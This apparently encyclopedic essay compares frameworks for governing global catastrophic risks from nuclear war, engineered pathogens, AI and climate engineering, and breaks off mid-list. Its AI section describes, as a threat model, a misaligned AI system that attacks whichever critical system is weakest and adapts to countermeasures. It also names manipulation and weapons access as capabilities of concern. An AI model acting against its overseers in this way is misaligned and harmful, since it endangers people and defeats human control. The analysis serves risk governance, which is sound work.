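# Governing global catastrophic risks from technology: frameworks for comparing risks and choosing where to intervene

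## What global catastrophic risks are and what a governance lever is

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event or process that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. Most lists include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An extreme technological risk is a global catastrophic risk that arises from making, using or losing control of a technology, so the term includes nuclear war but excludes asteroid impacts.

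Governments and international bodies have recently begun using these terms. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, prepared an assessment in response. At the United Nations, the note *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) called for a better understanding of the most extreme scenarios. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council commissioned a review to inform that note. The review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), found several definitions in use and none that the whole field accepts.

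### Rival definitions and thresholds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, spoke loosely of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", then added a figure of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh defined a global catastrophe without a number, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Two years later a report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, and many researchers now use that figure as shorthand.

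In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) raised the threshold to a loss of 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. For losses of 10% or more with the same disruption, they use a separate term, "global decimation risk". They intend 10% to mark a loss that humanity has suffered before and 25% to mark one that it has not, but concede that both figures are partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb.

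With a little over 8 billion people alive, the three numerical thresholds are now 10 million, roughly 800 million and roughly 2 billion deaths. Whether a past pandemic counts as a global catastrophe depends heavily on which threshold is used.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Over 10 million? | Over 10% of humanity? | Over 25% of humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 7 million, or up to 20 million on the highest estimates | Only on the higher estimates | No | No |
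| 1918 influenza | Up to 100 million, about 5.4% of humanity | Yes | No | No |
| Black Death, 14th century | From about 10% to over 50% of humanity, depending on the source | Yes | Yes, or on the line | Depends on the estimate |

The last row is awkward because Sundaram and Mani put the Black Death's toll at more than half of the global population, which looks too high. Other estimates give about a third of Europe's people, or around a tenth of humanity. The threshold that Kemp and colleagues chose depends on the lower figure. If the plague had killed half of humanity, a 25% loss would have a precedent too, and they would no longer have a reason to set the threshold there.

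A planner who adopts the lowest threshold has to prepare for a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, while one who adopts the 10% threshold can leave that to ordinary public health agencies and concentrate on much worse events. Yet the same pathogen might cause either outcome, depending on how it spread and how governments reacted. A threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which scenarios to study than for deciding which hazards to regulate.

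The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how severe an event must be to count as one, and comparisons go wrong when people overlook this. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6, and argued that underestimates of this kind steer money away from preparing for volcanoes. They may be right about the money, but the two estimates don't contradict each other, because an eruption could wreck harvests on several continents and still leave humanity able to recover.

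Definitions of existential risk raise a different difficulty. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Ord's is similar. Both go beyond extinction and require some view of what humanity's potential is. For that reason, Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition deeply ambiguous and prefer the term extinction risk, meaning the probability of human extinction within a given period. Sundaram and Mani's definition falls in between, covering extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The choice of definition matters for AI in particular. A permanent world dictatorship that used AI to keep power would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because it would close off better futures for good, but not obviously under Sundaram and Mani's,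 because society would not have collapsed.

Researchers also disagree on how the two categories fit together. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some treat existential risk as a subset of global catastrophic risk and others treat the terms as synonyms. Sundaram and Mani describe existential risk as a subset, but their working definition of global catastrophic risk covers only events less severe than existential ones, from which recovery is possible. The subset reading is more practical for governance, because nobody can know at the start of a nuclear war or an epidemic how severe it will become.

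There is also some dispute about how quickly a global catastrophe must unfold. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, definitions in the literature involve a decisive event, several simultaneous events or a single chain of events, so many small independent harms together do not count. Researchers at Cambridge have nonetheless asked whether a transmissible chronic disease, which would do its damage slowly, might qualify.

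### Four technological cases

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, separates natural threats, such as asteroids and volcanoes, from those people cause. He considers the first group unlikely to end the species. He is much less certain about the second, which includes nuclear war, biological agents and AI, and thinks this uncertainty justifies work on prevention. Four technological cases, three of them from the second group, cover most of the topic.

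A nuclear war would first kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and might then kill far more through hunger. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities could reach the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. The United States and Russia hold well over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons.

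An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen that someone had altered or built in a laboratory and that then escaped or was deliberately released. Specialists in global catastrophic biological risks also study natural outbreaks, but they use that term only for disasters that governments and the private sector could not control together.

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse a highly capable system or if the system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists manipulation, gaining access to weapons and building new AI systems among the capabilities of concern. Much of the policy debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

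Climate engineering by stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by putting particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. It differs from the other risks because its advocates propose it as a remedy for another danger, global warming. Kemp and colleagues judge that its middling outcomes may be better than the warming it offsets, but that its worst outcomes may be worse. They see the largest danger in termination shock, the abrupt warming that would follow if something interrupted the injections.

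### From lists of threats to shared frameworks

Scientists have warned of man-made global catastrophe since the first atomic bombs, usually one threat at a time. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the start of a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, was founded at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2011. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, describe considerable growth in the field over the past two decades, though it remains small. Sundaram and Mani, who work at the Cambridge centre, searched Scopus for publications up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk".

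Early researchers mostly sorted risks by cause. They took a trigger such as an asteroid or a war, traced how it could lead to disaster, and looked for a step they could block. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach and say its main weakness is that it works only when few paths lead to the disaster and researchers can model those paths simply enough to find a remedy. More recent work looks at the systems through which damage spreads and the weaknesses that allow an ordinary shock to become a global one.

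Governance still largely addresses the risks on the older list. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers nuclear weapons, with the International Atomic Energy Agency inspecting civil nuclear activities. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for verifying that states comply. The World Health Organization would probably become involved in a disease outbreak, whatever its origin. For AI, Sundaram and Mani find significant gaps in global governance and many proposals for filling them; one survey they cite sorted the proposed international institutions into seven types. Even the research on climate engineering is thin, and Kemp and colleagues report that the direct and systemic effects of aerosol injection remain under-studied.

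There are good reasons for this division of labour. An inspector who can account for uranium has no special expertise in virology laboratories, and Sundaram and Mani count nuclear weapons and biosecurity among the better governed areas. But the risks may share causes, routes of spread and remedies, and a body responsible for one hazard has little reason to look for them. Hostility between major powers makes nuclear war more likely and makes it harder for them to cooperate against a pandemic. Soot from a nuclear war and dust from an asteroid impact would both threaten the food supply by blocking sunlight, so food reserves, or ways of producing food with less sunlight, would help in either case. One catastrophe can also trigger another. If the world had come to depend on aerosol injection, a nuclear war that stopped the flights could bring rapid warming once the soot had cleared, when survivors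 were least able to cope.

It is still unclear how far the overlap extends. A pathogen and an AI model have little in common physically, and a rule that suits one may be useless for the other. Comparing risks is worthwhile when it reveals a cause or weak point that specialists in a single hazard would miss.

Risk studies and criminology both help with the comparison. Risk studies and disaster research divide a risk into the hazard, which is the source of potential harm, the exposure of people and systems to it, and their vulnerability, which is the weaknesses that make it more damaging. Some authors multiply the three together. Criminologists start from the offence. In situational crime prevention, they ask what opportunity an offender needs and how someone could remove it without first having to change the offender's character. Other criminologists study harm by companies and states, which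 is relevant here because these organisations build most dangerous technologies. Criminology is less useful where nobody intends harm or breaks a rule, as in a war that begins with a false alarm, and comparing those risks depends more on the methods of risk studies.

### Governance, levers and instruments

Governance includes the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use a technology. The Institute for Law & AI describes AI governance this way, and the same description fits the other three technologies. Governance therefore covers a professional code among biologists as well as government actions such as treaties.

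A lever is a point in the causal chain of a risk where an actor can deliberately lower the probability of the catastrophe or the harm it does. An instrument is the rule, payment, institution or technical measure the actor uses to do this. Suppose that building a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. Access to dangerous DNA is the lever, and a legal duty on those companies to screen their orders is one instrument. Legislators could instead act on the same lever by licensing buyers or making suppliers liable.

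The distinction matters when a measure falls short. If only some companies screen their orders, the problem is the instrument, and requiring more companies to screen might fix it. If an attacker doesn't need the companies, the lever itself is weak, and better screening would achieve little. Critics of a policy often confuse these two problems, although the first calls for amending the rule and the second for intervening at a different point in the causal chain.

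An instrument can also become less effective at controlling a lever over time. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases in which a law relies on a definition or number as a stand-in for what legislators care about, and the stand-in proves wrong or goes out of date. Its example is the US export controls of the 1990s. The lever was foreign access to powerful computers, and the instrument was a restriction on machines above a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that speed. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

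## Comparing risks by hazard, vulnerability, exposure and spread

Researchers have to describe risks in common terms before they can find an intervention that works on several at once. They can use the three parts into which disaster researchers divide a risk: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An earthquake (the hazard) becomes a disaster risk only if a city stands in the earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions cannot withstand shaking of that strength (vulnerability).

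Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied this division to existential risk. They first presented the work at a Cambridge conference in 2016. Their formula is:

*Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

In this version of the framework, the hazard comes from outside, vulnerability lies within social, political, economic and legal systems, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability.

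### Four kinds of vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerability and exposure by how people came to have them.

| Kind | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: comes with being human on Earth | People need an almost constant supply of food, water and air | Humanity shares a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive, or "indirect" for exposure | Nobody has built an asteroid defence, although the technology exists | Societies adopt nuclear power or synthetic biology for other purposes and so come into contact with their dangers |
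| Active, or "direct" for exposure | Electricity grids are centralised and uniform, so a solar flare could disable them | Private groups send signals to alien civilisations that might prove hostile |
| Intentional | Nuclear forces stay ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors | States keep nuclear weapons in order to deter each other |

The last three kinds of vulnerability match existing legal categories. A passive vulnerability is an omission, or failure to act. An active one corresponds to negligence, in which someone acts but takes too little care to prevent foreseeable harm. An intentional one exists because somebody wants it to.

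Under a launch-on-warning policy, a state prepares to fire its missiles as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The sensors can be wrong, so the policy makes an accidental war more likely. Planners accept this risk for the sake of deterrence because, as the economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out, weapons that had no chance of going off would deter nobody.

Liu and colleagues further divide passive and active weaknesses into built, institutional and cultural ones. A security flaw in a processor used in computers worldwide is a built weakness. Perverse incentives that stop officials from coordinating against a known risk are institutional, and ingrained distrust of the authorities, which hampers disaster response, is cultural. Liu and colleagues count stratospheric aerosol injection as a potential built weakness because an interruption could do so much harm.

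Sorting vulnerabilities this way helps identify who could act on them. Legislators cannot change an ontological vulnerability such as the human need for air, but people can build what has been omitted or take more care where there has been negligence. Liu and colleagues claim that the scope for law and policy grows steadily from the ontological kind to the intentional kind. The last step, to intentional vulnerabilities, is doubtful. A government could end launch on warning with an order, but it keeps the policy because it values the deterrent. Liu and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest treating ontological and intentional vulnerabilities as separate classes so that effort can go to more tractable ones.

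The boundaries between categories are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues class the lack of an asteroid defence as a passive vulnerability because the technology exists. Yet they class asteroids themselves as an ontological exposure, a category they reserve for threats beyond humanity's present technical means. They call power grids a vulnerability but suggest that the internet and global energy markets might be exposures. Two analysts could easily put the same weakness in different categories. This matters little if they use the scheme as a checklist, but it would make any comparison of risks based on counting entries unreliable.

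### The argument that hazards are not enough

Liu and colleagues built the scheme to support an argument about what the field overlooks. It runs as follows:

1. The outcome to avoid is an existential catastrophe, by whatever route it arrives.
2. One overwhelming hazard could produce that outcome, but other things could too.
3. Past civilisations often declined through slow interactions among many causes, and small shocks could bring down those that were already fragile.
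4. Civilisations that were once separate now form a single connected system, so a collapse that would once have stayed regional could become global.
5. A modest hazard could therefore lead to an existential outcome if vulnerability or exposure is high enough.
6. Work that blocks only the overwhelming hazards leaves these slower routes open and may barely lower the total probability.

They call the slower routes "boring apocalypses". Even these need an outside shock to turn a weakness into a catastrophe, but the shock may be small, or a long series of small ones that nobody notices.

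The first two premises are hard to dispute. Liu and colleagues do accept that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. For example, if a physics experiment could make the region around Earth uninhabitable, the only defence would be to prevent the accident.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which have weaker evidence. The historical collapses show that complex societies can fail slowly, but they were regional and left survivors, so they don't show that humanity can die out that way. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species*, offers some support to each side. According to *What could go wrong?*, an online survey of published lists of catastrophes, ÓhÉigeartaigh expects most single catastrophes to leave survivors somewhere. He worries more about cascading failures in power and food supply that would leave people less able to withstand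 the next disaster.

The conclusion also depends on how much of the total existential risk comes from overwhelming hazards, which nobody knows. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10%, and overwhelming hazards account for one percentage point of it. Eliminating all of them would still leave a 9% chance. If they account for nine points instead, eliminating them would remove most of the danger, and the field's old priorities would be about right. Liu and colleagues think the slower routes may well be more probable, but they give no estimate.

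They also claim that a narrow focus on hazards could increase the danger. A government that pays for more vaccine factories might treat the problem as solved and avoid harder reforms to its institutions. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and give no example of it happening. The same argument would also apply to other cheap measures, including ones that reduce vulnerability.

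### What the multiplication sign can and cannot mean

Liu and colleagues note that their formula expresses a relationship among variables and is not a mathematically valid equation. But because it multiplies the factors instead of adding them, it still implies that the risk is zero if any factor is zero. For example, a virus poses no risk if it can't reach anyone. Multiplication also implies that each factor matters more when the other two are high, so an evacuation plan is more useful near an active volcano than near an extinct one.

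For a single, well-defined hazard, the product can be an exact calculation. Imagine an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. It would reach a billion people and kill a tenth of them. Multiplying the three gives the expected deaths:

*0.001 per year × 1,000,000,000 people × 0.1 = 100,000 deaths per year*

Multiplying the hazard (a yearly probability), the exposure (a number of people) and the vulnerability (a fraction) gives an expected number of deaths per year. This number doesn't show whether a risk could threaten civilisation. A disease that reliably killed 100,000 people every year could have the same expected toll as a rare catastrophe, but it would never threaten civilisation.

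Most of the weaknesses that interest Liu and colleagues, such as public distrust of government or dependence on a few staple crops, have no such units. Analysts can score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, but the results are unreliable because the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose risk A scores 4, 2 and 2, while risk B scores 3, 3 and 2. Risk B comes out worse, by 18 to 16. If the top two levels were numbered 5 and 6 instead of 4 and 5, risk A would come out worse, by 20 to 18, even though the order of the levels is the same and there is no new information about either risk.

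The factors also influence one another. War, for example, could make the release of an engineered pathogen more likely while also damaging the hospitals that would treat its victims. Suppose that peace and war are equally likely. In peacetime the yearly chance of a release is 1% and the pathogen would kill 1% of the population. In wartime the figures are 9% and 5%. Averaging each factor separately gives a 5% chance of a release that kills 3%, for an expected yearly loss of 0.15% of the population. Calculating the loss in each condition first and then averaging gives 0.23%. Averaging the factors separately therefore misses about a third of the expected loss, because both factors are higher in wartime.

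The general rule is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

*average(H × V) = average(H) × average(V) + covariance(H, V)*

Hazard, vulnerability and exposure probably have positive covariances in many catastrophic risks, because a crisis tends to create new dangers while it weakens defences. Attackers also look for weak points, so high vulnerability can itself increase the hazard. The formula is therefore a useful reminder to examine all three factors, but it cannot rank nuclear war against an engineered pandemic.

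### Critical systems, spread and failures of prevention

Liu and colleagues explain how people came to be at risk, but say less about how a local failure becomes global. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes any catastrophe by three components, one of which is how it spreads.

The first component is the critical system that fails, which they define as any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort these systems into seven groups, from lowest to highest: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The higher groups depend on the lower ones; a food industry, for example, needs functioning ecosystems, which need a stable climate. Damage to the higher groups can still be deadly on its own, because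 food and health systems keep the population at its present size.

The second component is the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world. A crop failure in one region does not become a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. Some mechanisms are natural, such as winds and ocean currents, and others are human-made networks, such as air travel and the internet. Replicators spread by copying themselves, and may be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology. The most dangerous cases combine several mechanisms, such as a virus carried by air travelers.

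The third component is the failure to prevent or limit the damage. Avin and colleagues look for such failures at the individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond-institutional levels. A laboratory accident could begin with a technician who misjudges a danger, in an institute with too few staff, in a country where nobody enforces the safety rules. They also cite Fukushima, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were supposed to promote it too.

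Avin and colleagues combined the first two components in a grid, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other. For each of eight scenarios, they marked every cell where the scenario would be likely to undermine that system through that mechanism. Darker cells contain more scenarios. One scenario can occupy many cells. For instance, they link a natural pandemic to anatomical systems through biological replicators, transport networks, and air and water.

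The table below describes all eight scenarios in the same terms. The asteroid and pandemic rows follow examples from Avin and colleagues, while the other rows apply their categories in outline.

| Scenario | Critical systems at risk | How the harm spreads | A possible failure of prevention or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Sunlight, then food | Dust in the atmosphere | Nobody can deflect the object in time |
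| Volcanic super-eruption | Sunlight, then food | Volcanic particles in the atmosphere | Governments hold no reserves for a long winter |
| Natural pandemic | The human body, then health care | A pathogen and transport networks | Governments spend too little on monitoring animal disease |
| Ecosystem collapse | Ecosystems, then food | Natural cycles and trade | States cannot agree on limits to fishing or logging |
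| Nuclear war | Cities, sunlight and food | Soot in the atmosphere | Leaders fail to settle a conflict or recognise a false alarm |
| Engineered pathogen | The human body, then health care | A pathogen, transport networks and shared know-how | Nobody checks what a laboratory is doing |
| Weaponised AI | Digital systems, then power and other utilities | Computer networks and self-copying software | Operators leave essential systems open to attack |
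| Termination shock after climate engineering | Climate, then food | The atmosphere | Nobody can restart the aerosol flights |

Food appears in more than half of the rows. *What could go wrong?* also concludes from the original grid that the food system is especially vulnerable to many of the scenarios.

Avin and colleagues used a second grid, with the same axes, for six ways of reducing risk. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each act on a single cause. Limiting human contact during a pandemic acts on spread, and works whether the pathogen came from a bat or a laboratory. Restricting the diffusion of risky technologies could make it harder for small groups to build a pathogen, misuse AI or begin climate engineering on their own. Digital resilience protects computer systems from errors and attacks. The sixth is producing food without photosynthesis.

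The colours in the second grid show how many strategies address each cell. This is useful for finding gaps but less useful for judging safety, because three weak measures may protect people less than one strong one.

For governance, the main weakness of both grids is that they leave out the third component, the failures on which laws and institutions largely act. Avin and colleagues explain that including it would divide each scenario too finely. As a result, a pandemic that begins because a government neglected veterinary surveillance falls in the same cells as one that begins with a laboratory leak, although the two call for different policies. The grids can direct attention to pandemics or to food, but someone still has to work out which rule, budget or agency failed. The legal categories of Liu and colleagues help with this because they distinguish between omission, negligence and deliberate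 choice.

### One remedy for three causes of darkness

Loss of sunlight is the best example in this literature of a point where one intervention could address several risks. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war are very different hazards, but all three could block the sun.

A volcanic eruption would reduce sunlight mainly through gases, rather than the dust of an asteroid impact or the soot of burning cities. Stauffer and colleagues write that an eruption of magnitude 7 or more can send large quantities of gas high into the atmosphere, where it combines with water to form particles that reflect sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail, possibly for a decade or more. They cite estimates that between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people would lose calories in the immediate aftermath. They also report that as many as 5 billion people might die of hunger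 in a nuclear winter.

From this point on, the cause makes little difference to people who need food. Food that needs no sunlight, such as edible bacteria grown on natural gas or mushrooms grown on wood, would help in all three cases, whereas disarmament and asteroid deflection each address only one. Specialists in any one hazard might decide that such food is too expensive to develop for that hazard alone. Avin and colleagues argue that policies on alternative food may deserve more attention when planners consider the three hazards together, but they do not treat this as a reason to abandon disarmament or asteroid deflection.

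They add an important caveat. Relevance to several risks does not by itself give a measure priority, because planners must also consider probability, effectiveness and cost. The expected benefit of a food programme is a sum over the scenarios:

*expected lives saved = p₁d₁r₁ + p₂d₂r₂ + p₃d₃r₃*

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *d* the number of people who would otherwise starve and *r* the share of them whom the programme would save. A term with a very small *p* adds almost nothing to the total benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear winter and a severe volcanic winter each have a 10% chance this century, that an asteroid winter has a 0.001% chance, and that *d* and *r* are the same for all three. The asteroid winter then contributes about one part in 20,000 of the benefit. A measure that addresses three risks may therefore get nearly all of its benefit from one or two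 of them.

The share saved would differ as well. A volcanic eruption could leave most of the world's factories, ports and governments intact, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them, and survivors might have trouble building anything or persuading hostile neighbours to trade. Planners would therefore need a separate estimate of *r* for each, because a programme that works well after an eruption could work poorly after a war. The food would also do nothing for people already killed by the blast or the impact. It adds only to resilience, not to prevention or response.

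### Causes that belong to no single hazard

The sunlight example still begins with separate hazards that later converge. Researchers who study systemic risk also look for causes in how the world economy and its institutions fit together. Liu and colleagues define a hazard as external to human systems. That definition fits an asteroid, but states and companies build nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI within those systems, often because doing so helps them compete.

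Amplification is the process by which a shock does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up trade worth billions of dollars. Amplification happens after something goes wrong, whereas vulnerability exists beforehand. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Termination shock is an example, because aerosol injection would create the danger as soon as it began, but nobody would feel it until the flights stopped.

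Amplification often involves feedback. When grain prices rise sharply, some exporting countries ban exports to protect their own consumers. The bans reduce supply on the world market and push prices higher, which gives other governments a reason to impose bans too. Each government acts sensibly from its own point of view, but together they turn a poor harvest into a food crisis. A study of only the drought that caused the poor harvest would miss most of this process.

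Three long-term trends probably increase the scope for amplification. Countries trade and travel more, agriculture and industry rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and people depend more on technologies they couldn't replace. Each trend also has benefits. Trade, for example, lets a country with a failed harvest buy food elsewhere, so it protects against small shocks even though it helps large ones spread. Cutting these connections could cause more hunger in ordinary years than it would prevent in a catastrophe.

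Stauffer and colleagues tried to find out which hazards could grow into global catastrophes through such processes. They began with 302 hazards that the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council had already catalogued, ranging from floods to failures of infrastructure. They surveyed experts about which of these could escalate, used 254 responses, and picked the ten hazards on which respondents most agreed:

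- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

The ranking lists algal blooms beside nuclear winter, which suggests reading it with some caution. It measures how widely respondents agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how severe the hazard would be. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49% because 38 respondents thought they could escalate and 39 did not. The study dropped hazards with fewer than five responses, but a hazard that only a few specialists had considered could still outrank one that a much larger group had debated.

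The traits that the ten hazards share may be more useful than the list itself. Stauffer and colleagues found that, among other things, these hazards grow exponentially, overwhelm emergency services, erode trust between countries and cause changes that are hard to reverse. They argue that governments could prepare for these traits without knowing which hazard will come next. They also hope to identify "circuit-breaker" actions that would slow an escalation early. Some of the traits, such as global scope, are almost part of the definition of escalation, so they don't help predict it. The erosion of trust is more informative, because it gives governments a reason to agree, before a crisis makes them suspicious of each other, on how they will share information.

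Slow institutional decline also doesn't fit easily into a list of hazards. *What could go wrong?* describes a recent exercise in which 32 scientists proposed 96 neglected global issues and reduced them to 15. The 15 include governments' shrinking capacity to provide essential services and societies' declining ability to make decisions from accurate information. These declines would kill few people directly, but they would make almost every other catastrophe harder to manage.

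Nobody is obviously responsible for such causes. If most of the world's farmers planted the same high-yielding variety of wheat, each would gain from the choice, and no single farm would make a noticeable difference to the risk of a global crop disease. A court would not find the farmers negligent. A regulator could require more variety, but its own farmers would bear the costs while the rest of the world received most of the benefit. Omission and negligence require a duty to act, and for a systemic risk a legislature may first have to create that duty. Similarly, Stauffer and colleagues argue that no single institution has the legitimacy to take international action alone.

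Taken too far, a systemic view of risk could excuse people who have real choices. Nine states possess all the world's nuclear weapons, and a small number of companies build the most capable AI models. The systemic view is also of little practical use unless people use it to identify a particular connection, such as a port or a staple crop, that somebody could protect or duplicate.

### Where AI fits

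AI is hard to classify under these schemes because it is a general-purpose technology that people can use in almost every field. Liu and colleagues name it among the technologies that pose existential hazards, list it as an indirect exposure, and give misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not want, as an example of an intentional vulnerability. This last classification looks like a mistake, because they define an intentional vulnerability as one that somebody maintains for a purpose, and developers do not generally want their systems to be misaligned. Negligence would better describe a company that releases a system without testing it properly.

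One of their examples shows that AI can also lower one risk while raising others. AI-assisted surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pathogen, but a dictatorship could use the same tools to find and suppress its opponents. The tools could also weaken deterrence by revealing a country's hidden nuclear forces. An analyst who looked only at pandemics would count the surveillance as a benefit.

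Avin and colleagues gave AI one row, weaponised AI, which fits their categories for computer networks, digital replicators and sociotechnological systems. That row omits harm from systems not intended as weapons, although they mention accidents with advanced AI elsewhere. The catalogue that Stauffer and colleagues used had no entry for AI, as survey respondents pointed out. Stauffer and colleagues treat AI as a process that can magnify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities in many sectors, and also call it an existential risk in its own right.

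If AI could belong in nearly every cell, the grid no longer helps anyone decide where to act. The remedy is to classify particular uses of AI. Designing a pathogen with the help of an AI model belongs in the row for engineered pathogens, because the damage still depends on a biological agent that infects people and travels with them. Measures against engineered pathogens, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, should still work, although they may have to stop more people. An AI system that misreads a radar signal belongs with nuclear war, and an automated attack on power stations belongs with infrastructure. In these cases AI changes the probabilities and speed of events but leaves the causal chain recognisable, so the classification still applies.

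Planners can predict which critical systems a virus or soot threatens, because a virus infects certain tissues and soot blocks light. This is harder to predict for a highly capable AI system that acts against the people responsible for it. It might attack whichever critical system was weakest, by any open route, and change its approach when people responded. Most of the cells in its row would have to be marked, and protecting critical systems one at a time might only redirect the attack. Because the form of the attack would depend on where the weaknesses were, hazard and vulnerability, whose independence was already doubtful, would not be independent at all.

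The grid is less useful here for choosing where to intervene. Protecting food supplies and power stations would still reduce the harm, but it is more promising to intervene earlier, when developers train the system, decide what it may control and keep the ability to shut it down. AI therefore needs two entries in any comparison of risks, one as an influence on the other hazards and one as a hazard itself.

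## Prevention, response and resilience as layers of defence

A grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms doesn't explain why nobody stopped the disaster. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, build their classification around that question. They point out that harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, yet almost none could end the human species. Their explanation is that a risk must get past three layers of defence to cause extinction:

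- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all.
- Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows into a severe global one.
- Resilience makes it less likely that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Response here includes preparations made years in advance, such as a vaccine stockpile, as long as they limit damage that has already begun. Resilience means the ability of humanity as a whole to recover, so a world that lost most of its cities could still be resilient. The boundaries between the layers are loose, and one measure can strengthen several of them.

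### How risks get past each layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by origin to see how prevention could fail. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, start without human involvement. They sort the other risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm and by what those people know and intend.

| | Nobody involved foresees the harm | They foresee it but do not intend it | They intend it |
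|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk: a physics experiment has an unknown danger | Accident risk: a pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Malicious risk: terrorists release a pathogen |
| Many people | Latent risk: an industry does damage that appears decades later | Commons risk: countries keep burning fossil fuels despite the warming | Conflict risk: states go to war |

"Latent" has a narrower meaning here than in research on systemic risk, where it covers any dormant danger. Asbestos is a small-scale example of the narrower meaning, because builders used it widely before anyone knew it caused disease. The line between few and many people lies somewhere between 100,000 and a million. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think few plausible risks fall near this line, although it looks arbitrary. Most risks need either a small group, such as a company or a military unit, or roughly the population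 of a major power.

Each origin of risk suggests its own remedies. Astronomers can search for asteroids. Nobody can ban an unseen or latent danger, so the remedies have to be general, such as regular searches for new hazards and reliable channels for warning decision-makers. Engineers can make accidents less likely with fail-safe designs, or a government can replace an accident-prone technology with a safer one. Commons and conflict risks require cooperation, because the people involved may understand the harm and still gain from continuing.

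Blame can discourage people from creating risks, but it also gives them a reason to hide mistakes, which weakens both prevention and response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that accountability must be enforceable in practice.

How the damage grows matters most for response. A large risk does global damage before anyone can react. A leverage risk starts small and grows enormously in one or a few steps, usually because some system concentrates power, as the command of nuclear forces does. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does.

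Responders have few chances to stop a leverage risk, but blocking a single step can be enough. A cascading risk gives them more time, and early action is far more effective than late action. For example, if infections doubled every three days, a 30-day delay would mean about 1,000 times as many cases. Responders lose this advantage if the danger stays hidden, as with a disease that has a long incubation period, if it spreads too fast for institutions to act, or if it destroys the trust they need to cooperate. Response plans must also remain usable during the disaster. For example, responders to a power cut can't read instructions stored only on a computer that has lost power.

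The last classification covers what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the endgame, meaning how a global catastrophe could finish off the survivors. There are five possibilities:

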